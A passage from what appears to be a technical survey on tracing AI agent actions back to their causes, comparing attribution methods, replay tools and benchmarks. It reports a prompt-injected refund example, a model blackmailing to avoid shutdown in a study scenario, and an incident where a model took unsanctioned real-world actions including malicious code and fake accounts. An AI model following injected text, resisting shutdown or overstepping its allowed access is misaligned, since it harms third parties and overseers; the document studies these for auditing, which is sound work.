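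The average relative score doesn't determine the ranking either. At 10,000 tokens, if every irrelevant token scored 1, the 72 relevant tokens at 8.2 would rank in the top 72. If 99 irrelevant tokens scored 20 and the other irrelevant tokens scored about 0.81, the average irrelevant score would still be 1, but every relevant token would rank below those 99.

#### Removing the lowest-ranked tokens

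Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on the ranking. They removed tokens from question-answering prompts, lowest scores first, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. For Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 97% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradNorm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
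| AtMan | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

With 95% of the tokens removed, accuracy was 51.2% using ABO's ranking and 36.2% using AT2's. Rescaling the scores can't produce this difference, so ABO's ranking was better for this purpose. GradNorm's hit ratios were close to chance, yet removing the half of the tokens it ranked lowest left an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 45.5% for uniform scores. Methods with poor hit ratios can therefore still produce useful rankings, at least for discarding the bottom half of the tokens.

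The test has limits as evidence for audits. It used different models from the hit-ratio comparison and did not vary prompt length. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as multiple choice, where guessing should beat 0%, so heavy removal may have damaged the questions as well as the evidence. Accuracy also stays high if a method keeps one copy of a repeated fact and discards the others, but an auditor wants all the copies. The tests of TracLLM by Wang and colleagues, which count the malicious texts among those selected, are closer to an auditor's task.

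### Whether irrelevant text has no influence

The hit ratio counts any credit given to filler as an error. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that the filler has no causal influence on the answer. They checked that the model answered correctly with the filler present, but the filler could still have changed the answer's probability.

There is evidence that filler makes models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on math, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when whitespace replaced the irrelevant text, and when the models could attend only to the relevant tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved models' answers to HotpotQA questions by removing the passages AT2 ranked lowest. The effect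 may be smaller when the model only has to find and repeat a sentence. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that competing text, rather than length, is the problem in retrieval.

Such effects are probably too small to explain the low hit ratios. Suppose the filler lowers the probability of "Yin" from 0.99 to 0.90, and removing the secret sentence would lower it further to 0.0001. In log-probability, the filler's effect is about −0.1 and the secret sentence's is 9.1. The filler then accounts for about 1% of the combined magnitude, but every method except ABO gave it over 79% of the credit in the shortest Mistral prompts. One extra run without the filler at each length would measure the filler's influence instead of assuming it is zero.

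### How attention spreads out

Filler can affect the output because all the tokens compete for attention. Suppose one relevant token has a logit δ higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its attention weight is

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

With a fixed δ, this weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that in any Transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention over the whole input, every attention weight approaches zero as the input grows, because the logits stay within fixed limits.

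The theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest logits in Gemma 2B, a small language model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.69 across heads, with a maximum of 14.78. If these gaps stayed the same at other lengths, and one token had the highest logit while all others had the lowest, that token would get the following weights.

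| Gap | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 (average head) | 23% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 14.78 (widest gap) | 99.96% | 99.6% | 98% |

So an average head would lose its focus well before 60,000 tokens, while the sharpest could keep it. This is a reason to weight heads separately, as AT2 does. For a head to keep the same weight as the context grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, its gap must grow by ln 100, or about 4.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth and shows that replacing softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero avoids the need for it.

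In practice, attention to relevant text falls much more slowly than 1/n. *LongGuard* (2026) took six models that check text for unsafe content and measured how much attention they gave to an unsafe passage surrounded by harmless text. As the context grew 128-fold, from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention to the passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1. Relative to uniform attention, it rose by a factor of 25 to 43, so the passage's advantage over other text grew even as its total share shrank, as with AT2's scores. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the context, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone didn't reduce attention to it.

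Some attention goes to tokens for reasons unrelated to their meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first few tokens. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context. Attention-based scores can easily make sinks look like causes of the output.

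*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three reasons why attention-based attributions spread out: softmax weights disperse in long inputs, signals from distant tokens weaken as they pass through the layers, and the representations of different tokens become more alike. Attention Rollout, a method that multiplies attention weights across layers, adds up influence along every path, so it may collect many weak signals. The paper's alternative takes the strongest head in each layer and gives higher scores to tokens that keep strong attention throughout the model.

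They tested the methods on 350 questions with contexts averaging 169 tokens. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how near the top it ranked the answer's tokens. Rollout got 0.147, random scores got 0.113, and their own method got 0.601. Rollout was close to chance on texts shorter than an average unit of the refund transcript, so long-context dispersion can't be the main cause of that failure, although it could make Rollout worse on longer inputs.

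If dispersion affects the computation that produces the output, many tokens each influence the output a little, and a correct attribution should spread out too. If it affects only heads whose output the model barely uses, attention-based scores spread out while the true influence stays concentrated on a few tokens. Auditors can distinguish these cases by deleting units, but not by looking at attention weights alone.

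### What the stress test leaves open about Integrated Gradients

Zhang and colleagues tested Input × Gradient but not Integrated Gradients, although they cite the original Integrated Gradients paper for Input × Gradient. Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the real input only. This is the same as Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline and a single step at the end of the path. Input × Gradient therefore has the same weakness as a plain gradient when the model is almost certain of its answer, and its poor results don't show how an accurate path integral would perform at 10,000 tokens.

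Evidence is more favorable from in-context learning, where a model has to infer how to solve a new case from solved examples in its prompt. Datta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, found that integrated gradients reliably captured how much individual examples influenced a prediction. Later examples generally scored higher. Methods that don't use gradients found the same pattern, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of gradients.

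*Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process* (2024) tested whether attribution could identify the one example that revealed the task. Plain gradient norms often did better than Integrated Gradients on this test, although they were the weakest method in the hit-ratio test at 10,000 tokens. A method's success on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, so an auditor should test it on transcripts like the one under investigation, with causes planted in known places.

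### Failures on realistic tasks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors that models made on ordinary benchmarks, including agent transcripts averaging 12,374 tokens. For each error, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used AttnLRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits, as in the comparison between a refund and a status check. AttnLRP passes this difference back through the layers by fixed rules and needs only one backward pass.

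Only 17% of the agent failures were suitable. In 68% of the failures, Tan and colleagues could not find a single alternative token that led to success. This can happen when an agent lacks the ability to complete the task, or when its error builds up over many steps, so that no one token separates success from failure. The results therefore come from the failures that are easiest to analyze.

On a random sample of 60 failures from four benchmarks, masking the highest-ranked tokens always changed the model's prediction away from the error, and required masking 1.7 tokens on average. With gradient scores, it required 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Ten tokens held about 52% of the total attribution, much more concentrated than in the hidden-sentence test. But inputs on the other three benchmarks averaged only 54 to 169 tokens, and the published averages combine all four. Under uniform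 scoring, ten tokens hold 19% of the attribution in a 54-token prompt, compared with 0.08% in an average agent transcript. Tan and colleagues also excluded markers such as the one at the start of the text, because attention sinks gave them disproportionately high scores.

The masking result shows that the top-ranked tokens were important to the choice, but not that they caused the error. Masking a word that the sentence needs grammatically could also change the next token, and the comparison did not include masking random tokens. Changing the alternative left most of the ten highest-scoring tokens the same, an average of 7.5 across 12 cases with three other alternatives each.

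Tan and colleagues judged that the scores alone showed what went wrong in most of the agent cases they analyzed, usually that the model gave too little weight to relevant text. That judgment depends on who reads the scores. On a coding benchmark, two annotators initially agreed in only 47% of cases on whether the scores explained a failure, and in 88% after discussing the categories. Two auditors could draw different conclusions from the same scores for the refund transcript, so they should write down what would count as an explanation before looking at the scores.

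## When a cause acts through the agent's own intermediate text

After reading the planted sentence in unit 37, an agent may write a plan, say in unit 120, to give this customer a full refund, and later issue the refund without referring back to the sentence. By the time of the refund call, the plan is also in the context, and it predicts the call at least as well as the sentence does. An auditor who deletes the sentence but leaves the plan in place may therefore see almost no change in the call and credit the plan instead of the sentence.

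Some invented probabilities show how large the difference can be.

| | With the planted sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the plan | 60% | 2% |
| It issues the refund after writing the plan | 90% | 88% |
| It issues the refund without such a plan | 5% | 1% |

With the rest of the transcript held fixed, the planted sentence has a leave-one-out score of ln(0.90/0.88), or 0.02, and the plan has a score of ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9. But if the agent runs again from unit 37, it issues the refund in 56% of runs with the sentence (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) and 2.7% of runs without it.

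Both results are correct. The score of 0.02 is the sentence's direct effect on the call, given what the agent had already written. The fall from 56% to 2.7% is its total effect, which includes its influence on the plan. An auditor who wants to know what set off the refund needs the total effect. Shapley values computed on the fixed text don't measure it either. They assign 0.8 of a total of 4.5 to the sentence and the rest to the plan.

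Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Thought Branches* that a model's reasoning can carry an influence after its source is gone. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. For 40 questions where the hint worked, they took a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences after the same question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The credit that the reasoning absorbs from the hint can therefore be spread over many steps. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Scores for the text that is present can't reveal this part of the hint's influence,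 which works through what the model leaves out.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this absorption in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. As a model's reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. Of the relevant input tokens, 26% ranked in the top tenth when the model answered directly, but below 10% did when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is.

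### Passing credit back through a graph

CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, passes the plan's credit back to whatever produced the plan.

1. Use any attribution method to score each generated sentence against all the text before it.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their sum so that the shares for each sentence add up to 1.
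3. Arrange the shares in a table A, with one row for each sentence being explained and one column for each possible source.
4. Add up the influence along all paths, T = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because text can influence only later text.
5. Read off the shares of the original inputs in the row for the output.

The planted sentence, the plan and the refund form a chain of three nodes. We can add the customer's request as a competing source, with leave-one-out scores of 0.3 for the refund and 0.6 for the plan. The planted sentence still scores 0.02 for the refund, and it scores ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.4 for the plan.

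| Text explained | Planted sentence | Customer's request | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 85% | 15% | – |
| Refund, direct shares | 0.7% | 9.3% | 90% |
| Refund, with the plan's share passed back | 77% | 23% | – |

In the last row, the sentence's share is 0.007 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77. If the auditor had discarded the plan's share, the customer's request would have received 93% of what was left.

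However, the division in step 2 discards the size of the effects. Suppose the agent would almost always have written the plan anyway, so the planted sentence scores only 0.034 for the plan and the request scores 0.006. Their shares are still 85% and 15%, and the planted sentence still gets 77% of the credit. An auditor should check the raw scores along a path before trusting it.

Setting negative scores to zero also misses some real causes. If the planted text weakens a policy check, and the policy check makes the refund less likely, the two negative effects combine into a positive one that CAGE can't represent. The paper argues that negative scores make the propagated values unstable, and reports that allowing them worsened results in its tests.

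The tests covered five attribution methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each test deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability, which is smaller if the important sentences go first. CAGE reduced this area by an average of 11% on two datasets (multi-step questions and fact retrieval) and by 16% on math problems. It did better than the same methods without a graph in all 80 comparisons.

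The average gain was larger, at 40%, on a different measure for the math problems. This measure counts how many relevant sentences get between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Most of that gain came from methods that remove or replace text, while results for gradient methods were mixed. The measure is also poorly suited to audits, because a sentence that rightly received most of the credit would count as a miss.

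Building the table doesn't have to take much more computation than ordinary leave-one-out scores. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one unit at a time and read the log-probabilities of all later units from the same run. The whole table for 200 units takes about 201 forward runs. Gradient methods need separate backward passes for each generated sentence.

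### Errors along a chain

Passing credit back multiplies the shares along each path, so errors in the shares compound. If both links in the example are 20% too low, the indirect share falls from 0.765 to 0.49, an error of 36%. Over ten links, the product falls to 35% of its correct value if every estimate is 10% too low, and rises to 2.6 times that value if every estimate is 10% too high. If the 10% errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is about a third. Consistent losses are more harmful than random errors. If every step loses 10% of its credit to punctuation and other irrelevant text, only 12% is left after 20 steps.

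Multiplying scores along a path can also give credit to text that had no effect on the action. Suppose a customer's greeting leads the agent to write its plan in Spanish. Without the greeting, the exact words of the plan would be very unlikely, so the greeting scores high for the plan. The plan in turn scores high for the refund, so the product of the two scores is large. Yet the agent would have issued the same refund after planning in English, because the refund depended on the plan's content and the greeting changed only its language. Dividing the plan into smaller units wouldn't help here, since every sentence is in Spanish.

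An auditor who follows only the strongest path can still make these errors. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasons about a picture of an officer. The officer's cap, the relevant part of the picture, ranked 164th of 176 image pieces by direct score, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths. This example shows that many weak paths can outweigh a strong one, though not how often this happens.

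### FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

A graph over single tokens is expensive when the agent has written thousands of them. FlashTrace, the method of Pan, Liu and colleagues, therefore explains a whole span of text at once. Inside the model, attention adds a contribution z from each source token to the vector y of each target token. FlashTrace scores a contribution by how much smaller y would be without it:

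score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For a span, the program adds the target vectors and the contributions before computing the score. Each contribution is an attention weight times a vector that depends only on the source, so the program can add the weights first and multiply once per source instead of once per pair of tokens.

FlashTrace then takes a second pass, or hop. The first pass scores all earlier text by its contribution to the output. The second traces the reasoning tokens back to earlier text, weighting them by their first-pass scores, and adds the credit that reaches the input to the input's total. In the refund example, this gives the same 77% as CAGE. In a longer chain, one extra hop leaves much of the credit untraced. If 90% stays in the reasoning at each pass, the input has received 10% + 9% = 19% after two passes,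 and the other 81% remains in the reasoning.

Explaining a 5,000-token response took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest older method tested. That timing test used an input of only 100 tokens. The main accuracy tests on long-context tasks used 1,024 tokens, and Pan and colleagues extended one of them to 4,096.

FlashTrace's own results give little support for the second hop. On multi-step questions, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it. A stricter measure, which also checks the sizes of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. The best older method scored 0.146 and 0.228 on the two measures, so FlashTrace had nearly all of its advantage without tracing through the reasoning. This is likely because the tests rank only input tokens. If the reasoning takes a similar proportion of credit from each token,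 their order hardly changes.

DeltaTrace, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, introduce, avoids tracing by changing the value function. It explains the probability of the stored reasoning and the answer together:

log p(plan and refund | prompt) = log p(plan | prompt) + log p(refund | prompt, plan)

Removing the planted sentence lowers the first term by 3.4 and the second by 0.02, so its score is 3.42 and the plan can't hide its effect. Other attribution methods can use the same sum. In an agent transcript, the auditor would add up the terms for everything the agent wrote and leave out the tool results, which the model didn't generate.

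To divide the change among tokens, DeltaTrace runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the tokens in question masked. It then works backward through the network like a gradient calculation, but replaces each derivative with the actual change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. When two changing quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally between them. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward pass, and the scores add up to the measured change without discretization error.

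More than one division of the scores can add up to the exact total. For x₁x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the rule gives each input 1/2. For three factors computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although all three play the same role. A network that multiplied them in another order would get different scores for the same function, which Integrated Gradients rules out.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, DeltaTrace had the smallest deletion area of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On math problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. The two took about the same time, 11.4 and 12.2 seconds for 16 examples. The test somewhat favors DeltaTrace because it masks tokens the way DeltaTrace does and measures the probability of the full response, which is what DeltaTrace is built to explain. FlashTrace still did better when a question asked for four or eight separate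 facts.

If the value function includes the agent's reasoning, the scores also measure influence on how that reasoning is worded. Suppose that without the planted sentence, the agent would have reasoned from the parcel's delay to the same refund. Removing the sentence makes the stored plan much less probable, so the sentence scores 3.4, even though the agent would have issued just as many refunds without it. No calculation on the stored text can reveal this, because the text doesn't contain the alternative plan.

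### Running the agent again

Replay does generate the alternative plan. For the planted sentence, an auditor would proceed as follows.

1. Restore the agent's context and the state of its tools just after unit 37.
2. Make two versions, one with the original tool result and one with a harmless sentence in place of the planted one.
3. Let the agent continue from each version many times, generating every later step anew.
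4. Compare how often each version ends in a refund.

Both the unedited and edited versions need new runs. The original transcript contains a refund by definition, so comparing it with the edited runs would exaggerate the edit's effect if the agent issues a refund only some of the time without the edit.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers an open-source tool for this. Its main example is also a support agent that issues a refund after reading an injected instruction. The tool can resample a step from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or swap the model.

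Redrawing steps one at a time is useful when the auditor doesn't yet suspect a particular step, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose the decision in unit 120 has a 40% chance of leading to a refund, whatever came before. Redrawing unit 50 also redraws unit 120, so refunds fall from the observed 100% to 40% and unit 50 looks important, although it doesn't affect that chance. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose redrawing still has a statistically clear effect and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is unit 120, since redrawing anything later hardly changes the outcome.

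The result of this rule depends on the number of replays. With thousands of replays, a later step that prevents 1% of refunds would also have a clear effect and become the point of commitment. A better rule would also require a minimum effect size. The point of commitment is where the agent decided, which may be long after it read the text that led to the decision. To find that text, the auditor has to replace earlier tool results, as in the procedure above.

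When steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah estimates their Shapley values from replays that keep some steps as they were and redraw the others. In a simulated three-step process with two joint causes, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their sum was within 0.001 of the true total of 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known, but the validation covers only synthetic processes, so it doesn't show how well the method locates causes in a real agent's run.

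### A step or its exact wording

If an auditor redraws the plan and the agent writes "I'll refund this order in full" instead of "This customer gets a full refund", the replay tests only the wording, because the plan hasn't changed. Suppose 90 of 100 redrawn plans mean the same as the original and lead to a refund 90% of the time, while the other ten mean something different and lead to one 5% of the time. The gap between the two groups suggests that the plan matters a lot, but the overall refund rate of 81.5% makes it seem to matter little.

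Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, handled this by generating 100 continuations for each sentence and using a program that compares sentences to keep only those whose new sentence differed in meaning. They studied 20 solutions to hard math problems, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects on the final answer. Stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer at once instead made calculations seem most important. A calculation supplies the answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

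They also measured direct effects between sentences by blocking attention to one sentence and leaving the rest of the text fixed. These effects had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the total effects from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise explains some of the disagreement, but scores on fixed text are still a weak substitute for replay when the two texts are far apart.

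A removed idea can also come back later in the run, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They tested this in a scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects. An auditor who trusted the stated motive would have attributed the blackmail to the wrong sentences.

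They also found that handwritten insertions, such as a sentence expressing doubt, usually had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that its content doesn't matter, since the model may simply have ignored a sentence that didn't fit. This problem applies to edits of the agent's own reasoning; an auditor can edit tool results more safely because they come from outside the model.

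### How many replays an audit needs

To tell a refund rate of 50% from one of 30%, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor needs about 93 replays per version. The standard formula is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The number depends mostly on the size of the difference. The fall from 56% to 2.7% in the opening example takes only about a dozen replays per version, while 50% against 45% takes about 1,565.

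Testing many steps requires more replays per starting point, because at 5% significance about ten of 200 irrelevant steps would appear to matter by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 corrects for this but raises the number needed from 93 to about 242. Neighboring steps can share replays, since the runs that keep step 50 also redraw step 51. Even with sharing, 201 starting points would take about 48,600 replays, or 169 days on one machine at five minutes each.

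If the auditor first narrows the list to ten candidates, about 159 replays per version are enough, or 3,180 in all. The auditor can use attribution scores to choose the candidates, but leave-one-out scores on the final call would miss the planted sentence in the opening example. The list should therefore also include texts that score high for the plan, and any text from outsiders that the agent read before writing the plan.

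### Actions that can't be undone

An auditor with a complete log can easily restore the agent's context, but may be unable to undo what happened outside it. The agent may have sent emails, changed records or received answers from people who won't answer the same way twice. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

The refund case is simpler than most because the outcome is the call itself, so the replay can stop as soon as the agent makes the call, before any money moves. Earlier steps are harder to replay. Recorded tool results work only while the agent makes the same calls as before, but a replay is most informative when the agent does something different. The auditor then needs a copy of the system or a simulator. If the simulator gives implausible answers, the comparison partly measures how the agent reacts to them. Using the same simulator for both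 versions helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if one version makes more unusual calls than the other.

The model's outputs can also be hard to reproduce. Shah notes that commercial services can return different outputs even with randomness turned off, and recommends reporting how often an unedited replay repeats the original actions. If the match rate is low, a single run can't support conclusions, though a comparison of many runs can still be valid.

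### A replay of a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

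Repeating such a run against real people would be irresponsible, so *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replications of the evaluation. As in the original incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

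The replications show that the behavior wasn't a fluke of one run. The model's answers to direct questions are also evidence against the explanation that it attacked only where it couldn't tell that real people would be harmed. But they don't show that it knowingly chose to harm someone. It may not have worked out during the attack what it could work out when asked, because a long hacking task doesn't raise the issue as a direct question does.

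A replay that tells the model at the start that the target is a real, unrelated person would test whether missing information explains the attacks. An unchanged attack rate would count against that explanation, but it wouldn't show that the model's belief about the simulation was irrelevant, because the model might not believe what it was told. In a replication the people really are simulated, so a model that doubted the statement would be right. To test the effect of the belief, researchers would need evidence of whether the model accepted the statement in each run, so that they could compare attack rates between runs where it did and runs where it didn't.

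An unchanged rate would also not rule out a modest effect. If attacks occurred in 21% of runs, the same share as unsanctioned actions in the original runs, detecting a fall to half that rate would take about 190 replays per version. And a replay that changes one statement doesn't test the rest of the context. The wording of the task, the internet access or an early step in the model's own plan could also have contributed to the attack, and each would need its own replays.

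## How accurately agent actions have been traced to their sources

An auditor who can run replays for only ten units needs the real cause to be among them. To test attribution methods, researchers collect transcripts, label the cause of an action in each, and count how often a method ranks that cause first.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark for tracing agent actions to their sources, with 1,351 transcripts from three test environments. AgentDojo exposes agents to instructions hidden in tool results. Agent3Sigma Stage contains conversations in which an attack can build up over several turns, and Agent3Sigma Canary gives agents real tools and files. The action to explain serves the user's task in 409 transcripts, is unsafe in 532 and is a refusal in 410. Each of these actions is labeled with one primary cause. Some unsafe actions are also labeled with an attack chain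 (the components through which the attacker's influence spread) or an execution chain (the steps by which the agent carried out the action).

### Two methods that fail on different actions

Chen and colleagues tested two methods, leave-one-out scoring and Qian and colleagues' chronological method, incremental scoring. The table shows the share of actions for which each method ranked the labeled cause first. A distance of 1 means the cause came immediately before the action.

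| Action | Distance to cause | Transcripts scored | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | Any | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| | 1 | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| | 2 or more | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Any | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| | 1 | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| | 2 or more | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | Any | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| | 1 | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| | 2 or more | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

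The two perfect scores mean little, because in those transcripts usually only the system prompt and the user's request came before the action. In the other task-aligned cases, incremental scoring identified the right source almost four times as often as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did better on unsafe actions and refusals.

An invented example shows how this reversal can arise. An agent makes two calls, a status check that the customer asked for and the refund. With only the company's instructions in the context, each call has a log-probability of −40. Adding the customer's request raises this to −12 for the status check and −18 for the refund, because the agent now has a customer to help. Adding the tool result, which contains the order number and the planted sentence, raises the values to −1 and −2. If the auditor then deletes only the request, they fall only to −2 and −4, because the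 tool result still identifies the order.

| Call | Real cause | Incremental: request | Incremental: tool result | Leave-one-out: request | Leave-one-out: tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status check | Request | 28 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Refund | Tool result | 22 | 16 | 2 | 16 |

Incremental scoring ranks the request first for both calls, and leave-one-out ranks the tool result first for both, so each method is right about one call. Incremental scoring favors early components that make the action possible, while leave-one-out favors late components that nothing else in the transcript replaces. In the benchmark, the user's request, near the start of the transcript, typically causes task-aligned actions, while attacks and requests that the agent refuses often come later.

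The refusal results fit this explanation. When the cause came immediately before the refusal, incremental scoring ranked it first in only 18.0% of cases, but the average of 1 divided by its rank was 0.554, so the cause must have ranked second in at least 60% of cases. Some other component regularly ranked first, and the most likely candidate is an early one that set up the conversation.

On this benchmark, always choosing the component just before the action would be right for every transcript with a distance of 1, or 37.9% of all those scored. Incremental scoring was right in 36.9% and leave-one-out in 53.7%. For refusals alone, the simple rule would be right half the time. An attribution benchmark should report the scores of rules like this next to those of its methods, since a high score may only show that a method favors the part of the transcript where the source often is.

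Leave-one-out lost about 50 percentage points on unsafe actions and refusals when other components separated the cause from the action, while incremental scoring lost 5 to 11. We would expect this if the intermediate text absorbs the original cause's influence, although the more distant cases also have more candidates to choose from. On unsafe actions, leave-one-out reached about 60% in AgentDojo and Stage but only 32.5% in Canary, where incremental scoring did slightly better, at 36.8%.

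Leave-one-out placed 64% to 90% of execution-chain components among its top three, depending on the environment, but only 21% to 29% of attack-chain components. Incremental scoring found 47% of the attack-chain components in Stage, 63% in Canary and none in AgentDojo. Canary has only 12 such chains, however. An auditor who used only leave-one-out would therefore mostly see how the agent carried out an attack and miss how the attacker prepared it.

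#### Why the original tests looked better

Qian and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for their own method, which uses incremental scoring and then applies the drop and hold tests to sentences. They tested it on eight transcripts they had constructed. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

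Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The drop and hold tests ranked a correct sentence first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the advantage probably comes from two cases. Requiring all five to agree also leaves mainly the obvious sentences.

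These figures measure only the second stage, which ranks sentences within a component that the first stage has selected. When Chen and colleagues tested the first stage, it ranked the wrong component first for about two thirds of unsafe actions. The second stage can't correct that error, because it tests only sentences from the selected component. An auditor using this method should pass several components to the second stage, including any that leave-one-out ranks highly.

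### Answering a specific audit question

A3Bench (September 2026), the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that includes the canceled flight, gives the attribution method a question as well as a transcript. Its 1,396 questions are about which policy governed an action, where a parameter came from, how an earlier failure led to a later action, or what led to unsafe behavior. The median transcript has 23 steps before the action, and the median source is five steps back.

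GPT-4.1, which produced most of the transcripts, is available only as a commercial service, so an outside auditor can't compute its gradients. Liu and colleagues instead use three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to read the stored transcripts. These models only have to find the source of an action, whereas AttriBoT's proxies have to approximate a larger model's scores.

1. Each proxy model chooses between the recorded action and the question-specific alternative described earlier.
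2. A backward pass gives the gradient of this preference for every token's embedding. The sum of the gradient's absolute values is the token's sensitivity, aᵢ.
3. The program multiplies aᵢ by exp(Rᵢ/τ), where Rᵢ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words. A smaller τ gives the question's wording more weight.
4. It adds the results within each unit and divides by the square root of the unit's length.
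5. If all three proxies rank the same unit first, that unit is the answer. Otherwise, a model with 4 billion parameters chooses among the units that any proxy ranked in its top three.

Steps 1 to 4 need two forward runs and one backward run per proxy. ContextCite used 64 forward runs per question, and leave-one-out used about 41. On the 1,041 test questions, the methods ranked the labeled source first this often:

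| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Granite 3.3 2B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 25.9% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 45.2% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| ContextCite | 42.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Question-specific gradients | 37.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% |

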